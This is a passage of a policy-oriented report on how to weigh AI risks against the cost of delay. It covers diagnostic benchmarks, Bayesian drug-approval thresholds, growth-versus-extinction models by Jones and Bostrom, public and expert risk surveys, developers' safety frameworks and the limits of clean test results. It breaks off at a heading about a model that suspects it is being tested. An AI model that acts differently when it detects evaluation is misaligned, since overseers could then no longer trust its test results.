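Results from simulated cases come sooner and look more dramatic. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and check one another's reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

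These figures show that the system is very good at diagnosis when someone has already written up the case, but not how many patients would recover because of it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports the objection that hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, who did not take part. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

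Suppose one patient in 100 has a case this hard, and the system is right 47 percentage points more often than the doctor. If doctors accept half of its corrections, and a correct diagnosis changes the outcome for a third of those patients, then about eight patients in every 10,000 benefit (0.01 × 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.33). Across a country, that could be many people. Only the 47 points come from the study, and the other figures are assumptions. A hospital trial would measure them, along with any harm from doctors following wrong advice.

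### How much evidence to demand for a new drug

For decades, drug regulators have had to deal with the harm that waiting can cause. In a typical trial, they want a result so strong that a useless drug would produce it at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, ask whether that threshold should be the same for every disease. They use Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the chance that a drug works with the harm each possible mistake would do.

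Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects. Call that harm c₁ per patient. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with the disease, a harm of c₂ each. Comparing the two expected harms after the trial gives a simple rule, which is another form of the break-even calculation:

Approve if the chance that the drug works > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

In the working paper that preceded the published study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set c₁ at 0.07, using US figures on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They estimated c₂ from the deaths and disability each disease causes, on a scale where 1 is death. They assumed before each trial that the drug had a 50 per cent chance of working. The last column of the table follows from the rule above.

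| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold for a useless drug | Chance of working needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The usual threshold of 2.5 per cent is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best threshold in the published version is 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, where it is 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. Worse diseases call for less evidence because patients with a poor prognosis lose less by trying a drug that fails.

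Montazerhodjat and Lo rightly base their severity figures on the treatments patients already have, so the comparison is with existing care. They also rightly count the harm from delaying a good drug separately from the harm of rejecting it. In their model, the delay from a pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients in each group does about 4 per cent as much harm as never approving the drug.

But the model's estimate of the benefits is generous. It sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the full burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. If a pancreatic cancer drug relieved only a tenth of that burden, c₂ would fall to about 0.07, and the drug would need a 50 per cent chance of working rather than 9 per cent.

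The right threshold also depends on the chance that a drug works before it is tested. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, about 70 per cent of the drugs a regulator approved at the 27.9 per cent threshold would be useless, so it should choose a stricter one. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats such starting chances as information from before the study, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

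The same reasoning applies to AI. A clinic with no radiologist could reasonably adopt screening software on weaker evidence than Sweden needs, because its patients lose more by waiting. But it would have fewer people to notice the software's mistakes, which raises c₁.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

No trial can measure what the world would lose by holding back advanced AI as a whole, so economists and philosophers have built models instead. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but might kill everyone. Society should keep it running while

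g > δ × v

Here g is the economic growth the AI brings in a year, δ is the chance that it causes human extinction in that year, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average spending. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average spending at about $40,000 a year, which makes v about 6.

Suppose AI brings 10 per cent growth. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, growth must exceed 6 per cent to justify running the AI, so it should run. If the risk is 2 per cent, growth must exceed 12 per cent, so nobody should switch it on. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than the one percentage point that reverses the conclusion here.

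As people get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more, so v rises. At a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon v reaches 10 depends on *risk aversion* (γ), which here measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. With γ at 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent risk.

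In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once, on the day it adopts AI. If U stands for total welfare, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones compares AI that brings 10 per cent annual growth with AI that makes everyone infinitely rich straight away. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and 1 per cent of people die each year. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction:

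| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. Medical advances that lengthen lives would justify a much larger risk, because they add years of life, which is also what people would lose in an extinction.

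Jones also counts people who have not been born yet, and giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not improve health, since extinction would destroy a longer future. It rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

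That last result depends on the odd assumption that, without AI, the death rate stays at 1 per cent for ever. If ordinary medicine would halve that rate in a century or two, future generations would get the longer lives anyway, and only the generations in between would lose out from rejecting AI. This matters more in models that give more weight to the distant future.

Jones also acknowledges that the model omits safety research, although waiting for a safer AI might be best, and that it treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would dispute this. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the new version favours a pause in some cases. A model this sensitive is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter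 than for choosing a policy.

### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than people and asks when launching it would be best for those alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that death rate, people would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

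(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching today with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option to wait while researchers make the AI safer. Rearranging its solution shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

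Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch when the risk reaches about 19 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent if it halves each year. The acceptable risk is 97 per cent when the calculation doesn't allow for delay.

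The best delay also depends on how people value their own future. In the table, drawn from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk starts at 50 per cent. Each results column after the first adds an assumption to the one before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Every year of life counts equally | Later years count 3% less per year | Life is twice as good after launch | People are also risk-averse |
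|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the best wait is a few years under almost any of the assumptions, but when it barely improves, the best choice depends heavily on them. For example, discounting later years by 3 per cent changes the best choice from launching now to never launching, because centuries of extra life then count for little. Assuming that life also becomes twice as good changes it back to launching now.

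Bostrom's model assumes mild risk aversion. He notes that few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying at once. Under his medium setting, with no discounting, a person would take that gamble if the chance of success were about 60 per cent. People who would refuse it at those odds should wait longer than the table indicates.

In later versions of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before launch. Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system usually fails. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after the system is ready and cuts the average risk from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, because good results make further waiting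 unnecessary.

### What changes if future people count

Bostrom deliberately leaves out everyone who has not been born. For someone who wants humanity to survive as long as possible, a year's delay costs much less, because the deaths of individuals do not end humanity. What matters is the chance that something else causes extinction in the meantime. If that chance is h a year, and a successful launch would remove it, the best moment to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

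h / (h + r)

If h is 0.1 per cent, the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent. In Bostrom's basic model, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait is eight months. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and finds that a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

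Critics object to how much the paper leaves out. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for it. One commenter on the paper says the calculation is technically correct but has "close to zero relevance for policy", and points out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The commenter expects readers to remember the paper's surgery metaphor and forget the conditions attached to it.

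Bostrom replies that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complete view, and that it helps to work out its implications separately. That is a fair defence. He also says that the models do not support any particular policy by themselves, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as becoming permanent. But anyone using his results for a real decision has to add the considerations he left out, and counting future generations is enough to change a result from eight months to 29 years.

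### Common errors in estimating the cost

One error is to assume that people would have no service without the system, when in fact they would use an existing one. A medical chatbot may greatly help someone who cannot see a doctor, but someone who would otherwise have phoned a nurse benefits only as far as the chatbot is better than the nurse. The existing service can also improve. If ordinary cars get better automatic brakes, human drivers will set a higher benchmark for driverless cars.

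Another error is to treat a delay as a permanent loss. If the fictional benefits system is sound, postponing it for one year loses only a fifth of what it would achieve in five years, and appeals might later correct some of the extra wrongful refusals. Delay is much more serious for a patient with a fast-growing cancer. An estimate should therefore include the length of the delay and which losses people could recover afterwards.

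Supporters of a system may also treat its promised benefits as proven. They should multiply each benefit by its likelihood, as assessors do with harm.

This correction has little effect when the promised gain is very large. If superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left them with 40 years, the average would still be 176 years, and Bostrom's limit would fall only from 97 to 77 per cent. Only overwhelming evidence about the probability of the gain would change the answer, so anyone who finds that result absurd has to question whether such a large gain should dominate the calculation at all.

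Finally, a total can hide that some people gain while others are harmed. The benefits system reduces wrongful refusals from 4,000 to 3,000, but these may be largely different people. If only 1,000 claimants are on both lists, the system spares 3,000 people a wrongful refusal and wrongly refuses 2,000 whom officials would have approved. Those 2,000 can reasonably object even though the total fell. Bostrom finds a similar conflict over superintelligence, where old, ill or poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people do.

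The agency can measure the overlap by having officials and the software decide the same sample of claims. If the software makes most of its errors on claims from people with one rare illness, officials could keep deciding those claims while everyone else benefits from the software.

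## Surveys of how much risk people and organisations accept

Suppose two directors at the fictional benefits agency agree on every estimate. Both believe the system has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault and that the agency could undo 80 per cent of the refusals a fault caused. On those estimates, full use now would avoid 3,800 lasting wrongful refusals over five years on average, and a pilot would avoid 3,260.

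The first director chooses full use because its average outcome is better. The second will not accept more than a 5 per cent chance of the system causing 500 more lasting wrongful refusals in a year than it prevents. Full use has a 20 per cent chance of causing 1,000 more, so the second director chooses the pilot, knowing that it will probably help fewer people.

The two directors disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, and neither has made a mistake. More research will settle the argument only if it changes the estimated chance of a fault enough to satisfy both.

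### How the UK Government asks departments to state their appetite

In its AI Risk Management Toolkit, the UK Government calls defining risk appetite the most challenging part of managing risk. It says senior leaders should set the appetite for the whole organisation if possible, ideally with sign-off from the departmental board. Teams then compare each risk with the appetite before they plan any safeguards. Setting the appetite first should stop a team from deciding how much risk is acceptable after it has grown attached to a project.

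The toolkit gives example wording for five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", in each of nine risk categories. The table shortens the wording for the fairness category, which includes people's rights, and adds what each level might mean for the benefits system.

| Appetite | Projects the department would consider | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | None that may affect anyone's rights | Reject the system |
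| Minimal | Low chance of harm to rights, essential to delivery, with significant safeguards | Let the software approve claims but never refuse them |
| Cautious | Little chance of significant harm, and benefits outweigh the risk | Wait for tests that make a fault look unlikely |
| Open | Possible harm, if benefits outweigh the risk and controls are in place | Run a pilot |
| Eager | High risk of harm, if the benefits could be exceptional | Start full use now |

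The estimates are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the level the board chooses. That level also determines whether officials consider what would be lost by not deploying the system. At "cautious" and above, they weigh the benefits against the risk. An "averse" department would reject the system without considering the 4,000 claimants its own officials wrongly refuse each year.

The UK Government warns that without "clearly defined and measurable" levels of acceptable risk, staff will struggle to manage risk and innovation will suffer, but its own example levels are not measurable. A "minimal" department accepts a "low chance" of harm to rights and a "cautious" one accepts "little chance", and two officials could easily disagree about which is stricter. For harm to people and the environment, an "averse" department rejects projects with a "high chance" of harm. Read literally,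 this permits a medium chance, which the "minimal" level forbids even though it is meant to accept more risk than "averse".

For contestability, an "averse" department rejects any project whose decisions someone might contest. A benefits system with a good appeals process would fail this test, even though the right to appeal protects claimants.

The UK Government tells departments to adapt the examples. The benefits agency could replace "little chance" with the second director's limit, which specifies an event, a period and a probability.

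### Voluntary and imposed risks

Research on acceptable risk began by studying people's behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from activities such as skiing, smoking and using electricity with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

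A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice accepts the risk voluntarily. A disabled claimant cannot choose another benefits agency, so the risk from the agency's software is involuntary. On Starr's reasoning, the agency should meet a much stricter standard than the chatbot's maker, even if the possible harm is equally severe.

Starr assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. But people may put up with a danger, such as pollution from a nearby factory, because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it, not because they find it acceptable.

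For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. The respondents thought that many of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption.

The participants also rated qualities of each risk, such as whether people chose it, understood it or could control it. Two broader qualities accounted for most of the differences: how unfamiliar the risk was, and how much dread it caused, including how likely an accident was to be fatal. Participants would accept more risk from familiar activities than from unfamiliar ones with the same benefit. They rated nuclear power high on both unfamiliarity and dread, so they wanted it to be far safer than its record of deaths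 alone would suggest.

The sample was small and unusual, but psychologists have since used the method to study many technologies. It helps explain why people can react very differently to two risks with the same expected harm. It is harder to decide whether a regulator should follow those reactions. People's inability to refuse a risk seems a good reason for a stricter limit. Unfamiliarity seems a weaker reason, because it may fade without the danger changing.

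### British limits on the risk of death

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, put numbers on similar ideas in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that workers should normally face an annual risk of death of no more than one in 1,000, and members of the public who have a risk imposed on them no more than one in 10,000. It regarded a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. The limit for workers is looser partly because they have some choice and are paid, but the difference is tenfold, compared with Starr's thousandfold.

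Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British case law from 1949, this means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and the software's mistakes give each patient a one-in-50,000 annual risk of death. A second check would prevent one death a year and cost £3 million. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the check would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The British rule would probably still require it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million.

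A fixed upper limit can do harm when the existing service is also dangerous. If the software's mistakes carried a one-in-5,000 risk of death, it would exceed the limit for the public. But if nurses doing the same job made fatal mistakes twice as often, banning the software would lead to more deaths. The Health and Safety Executive allowed exceptions to the upper limit, and this would be a good case for one.

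### Whether AI is 4,000 times too dangerous

Surveys suggest that the public wants AI to be very safe. Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed by the university expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel adds that forecasters' estimates put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation, and AI experts' estimates put it 30,000 times higher.

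Noetel's article does not show how he calculated these ratios. It puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which roughly matches the five full Dreamliners a day that he asks readers to imagine crashing.

The ratio probably comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, and counting only a tenth of them as dead in catastrophes short of extinction, the expected number of deaths is

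0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million

Spread over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the aviation figure. The AI experts in the tournament gave a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, including a 3 per cent chance of extinction. The same calculation gives 4.2 million deaths a year, or about 28,000 times the aviation figure. Both results are close to Noetel's.

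If this is how he built the ratio, it compares a count of actual deaths with an average over possible futures, most of which contain no such catastrophe. About two-thirds of the 44 million comes from the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, so a small change in that guess would change the ratio a lot.

The ratio also compares total deaths, whereas the aviation standard that Noetel quotes is a risk per flight of one in 30 million. If people used AI a trillion times a year, 600,000 deaths would mean one death in about 1.7 million uses, making each use 18 times as dangerous as a flight. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as a plane may also have been thinking of a driverless car or a medical chatbot rather than extinction.

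The same forecasts look less extreme when expressed as a yearly risk to each person and compared with the British limits. An average of 590,000 deaths a year among eight billion people is a risk of about one in 13,500 each, slightly below the limit of one in 10,000 for the public. The AI experts' figure is about one in 1,900, well above that limit.

The Health and Safety Executive had a separate limit for large accidents at a single industrial site. It considered the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the chance was above one in 5,000 a year. The superforecasters' 2.13 per cent works out at about one in 3,500 a year, for an event that would kill at least 800 million. AI as a whole is not one industrial site, but this risk would exceed any limit that becomes stricter as the death toll rises. The forecasts therefore support Noetel's broader point that AI is riskier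 than people want, even though the figure of 4,000 is not robust.

### Trading delay and benefits against catastrophe

The Queensland survey also asked Australians what they would give up for safety. According to Noetel, 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

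These answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's simplest calculation, in which 20 extra years of life would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent. People may care about their descendants, a concern Bostrom deliberately left out, or they may doubt the promised benefits or refuse on principle to gamble with everyone's lives. The percentages alone do not show which of these reasons apply. The difference matters for policy because better evidence of benefits would persuade people who doubt them, but not people who object to the gamble itself.

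People who work in security disagree more about where to draw the line. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the government. One question was how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI:

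| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to below 5% | about 15% |
| 5% or more | 26% (including 12% who chose 20% or more) |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than ten million people before 2050. They report that 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions placed the risk at or above their own limit. About 25 (45 per cent) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine (16 per cent) chose the same range for both. Those nine could have put the risk above or below their limit, because someone who chose "1 to 5 per cent" twice might have meant a 2 per cent risk and a 4 per cent limit, or the reverse.

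Many people who know the field think the risk is already more than society should accept. But when respondents were asked to choose between safety and speed, only 32 per cent leaned towards safety, while 29 per cent leaned towards speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance. Some may think that slowing down in the United States would not reduce the risk if other countries carried on.

The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The sample may therefore include too many people who were already worried.

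Americans in general are evenly divided when a question does not mention catastrophe. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 Americans surveyed in May 2026, 35 per cent agreed with the statement "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", 37 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent did neither. Reversibility has much broader support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would object to an off switch when the question mentions no downside, so this is weaker evidence than the answers to the Australian questions about delay.

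### Experts and the public in Germany

AI experts are more positive about AI than the public. This could be because they expect less harm or because harm matters less to them. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

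The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

They then estimated how each group's overall judgement depended on its ratings of risk and benefit:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

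A point of benefit counted 3.19 times as much as a point of risk for experts, and 1.95 times as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference, which looks like evidence that the two groups have different appetites for risk.

Experts give risk less weight than the public does, but this explains almost none of the gap in their average judgements. The gap comes mainly from experts seeing less risk and more benefit. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives an overall value of −20.1, nearly the same as the public's own −19.7, because the experts' lower baseline roughly cancels out the lower weight they give risk.

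The disagreement between the groups might therefore narrow if they had the same information, unlike the one between the two directors. This is not certain, because rating something as "useful" is partly a value judgement. People also tend to rate things they like as both safer and more useful. In the public sample, ratings of risk and benefit correlated at −0.64, which suggests that many people judged the two together instead of estimating each separately.

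The samples differed in other ways too. Most of the experts were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and publicly available email addresses, so the results may not apply to experts who work for AI companies.

Another German survey suggests that people don't always compare AI with what it would replace. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to read a story in which a tenant and a landlord both used AI for legal advice in a dispute. When the two could not agree, another AI system settled the case without a human judge. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

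The average score was 3.29 for the legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, although the EU AI Act classes only the second use as high-risk. The scores may be similar partly because a rent dispute has fairly modest stakes. A story about a criminal trial might have produced a larger difference.

In Kieslich and colleagues' survey, respondents who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept its risks, but respondents' opinions of the existing German legal system made no significant difference. If they had been comparing AI with that system, those who thought human judges were unfair should have been more willing to accept an AI judge. Respondents apparently assessed the technology largely on its own, much as governments do in their questionnaires.

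### What AI developers commit to

Companies that build the most advanced AI publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10.

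Several developers described outcomes they wanted to prevent. For misuse, xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the 12 developers expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

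Without a probability, these figures are a poor measure of risk appetite. Two companies could publish the same commitment to preventing 1,000 deaths even if one would accept a one-in-ten annual chance of causing them and the other only one in a million. A lower threshold for harm is not necessarily stricter either, because a 1 per cent annual chance of killing 100 people and a 0.1 per cent annual chance of killing 1,000 both amount to one expected death a year.

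Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer documented how it had set its risk tolerance, and almost none committed to seeking outside advice or public input. Several developers measured risk relative to competitors. If every company accepts a little more risk than the last one to release a model, these small increases can add up to a large rise in the risk the whole industry accepts.

The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks and developed the standard used for the scores. A low score means a company has published few commitments of the kind SaferAI recommends. The company may have stricter private limits, but outsiders cannot hold it to them.

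### Who should set the limit

Developers know the most about their systems and can revise a limit quickly when the technology changes, but they profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Kieslich and colleagues describe a similar problem in the EU, where companies have wide discretion over how they assess risks and the law does not require them to consult the public.

Some laws strengthen developers' commitments but still let developers set their own risk limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This makes precise commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had broken a commitment to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

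In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and the manufacturer has to prove that its aircraft meets it. When regulators developed the rule that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

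1 / 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The first two numbers came from accident records, and the third was assumed for convenience. Regulators chose the standard of "no worse than today" themselves, since no record could show that it was good enough, and passengers kept flying.

A regulator could set a similar rule for the benefits system, allowing no more wrongful refusals than officials make now. It could not do the same for an AI-caused pandemic, because there is no existing accident rate to use as a baseline. It would have to choose a limit directly and then rely on disputed estimates to decide whether a company had met it. Regulators also have biases, since the public blames them for accidents more often than for delays.

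The case for involving the public is that how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Even if testing shows that the software would wrongly refuse 3,000 people where officials wrongly refuse 4,000, someone must still decide whether that gain justifies harming some claimants whom officials would have approved. Engineers have no special authority to decide this, and the people at risk have a strong claim to be heard.

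Surveys alone are a poor way to find out how much risk people will accept. People who say they want AI to be as safe as flying may have no probability in mind, and their answers depend on whether the question mentions extinction, delay or an off switch. Most respondents also face little risk from the system they are asked about, so a national majority might accept faster decisions on benefit claims even if these harmed a few thousand disabled people.

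A sensible division of responsibility would have experts estimate the risks, elected politicians set the limit after hearing from the people affected, and a regulator check whether companies meet it. The limit would still be a judgement, but voters could see who had made it and vote them out. Both are difficult when a company sets its own limit without publishing a number.

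## Decisions where the risk cannot be known

A regulator can enforce a limit on risk only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. The benefits agency could find out by checking a year of its software's decisions. For a new kind of system, or a disaster that has never happened, there may be no reliable figure to compare with the limit, but someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

### Kinds of uncertainty

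In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An AI adviser used by every customer of a large bank might start a run on the bank, and this is a case of uncertainty because nobody can look up how often that happens, as an insurer can with house fires.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat known and unknown odds differently. Suppose one jar holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first jar, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second jar's mix can justify this, because it would have to include fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, yet add up to 100.

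In the formula for expected harm, a 20 per cent chance of a fault counts the same whether the estimate comes from 10,000 checked claims or from an engineer's hunch. A practical reason to treat the two estimates differently is that more testing could change the engineer's estimate a lot but would hardly change the one based on checked claims.

A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to handle, because the analysis contains no probability for it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The predicted range accounted only for uncertainty about the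 reactions the designers had considered.

Some risks go unforeseen because nobody looked for them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. An advanced model's capabilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A team can find some unforeseen risks by spending a few days looking for them, but it can never know how many remain.

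### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical *rule of three*, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If people use the system a million times a day, that limit allows 300 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

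Testing alone cannot establish very low risks. Showing that an aircraft has a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which cannot be done for a neural network.

The rule of three also requires the tests to resemble real use. Suppose one claim in 50 at the benefits agency involves a rare illness, and none of the 10,000 test claims did. The clean result provides no information about those claimants, and the software could wrongly refuse all 2,000 of their claims in a year. Even a test with the right proportion of these claims would include only 200, and the upper limit for that group would be 1.5 per cent.

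Tests also provide less evidence when they resemble one another. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 questions 100 times each, a model that handles one version of a question correctly will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 would, which raises the limit from 0.03 to 3 per cent.

### When a model suspects a test

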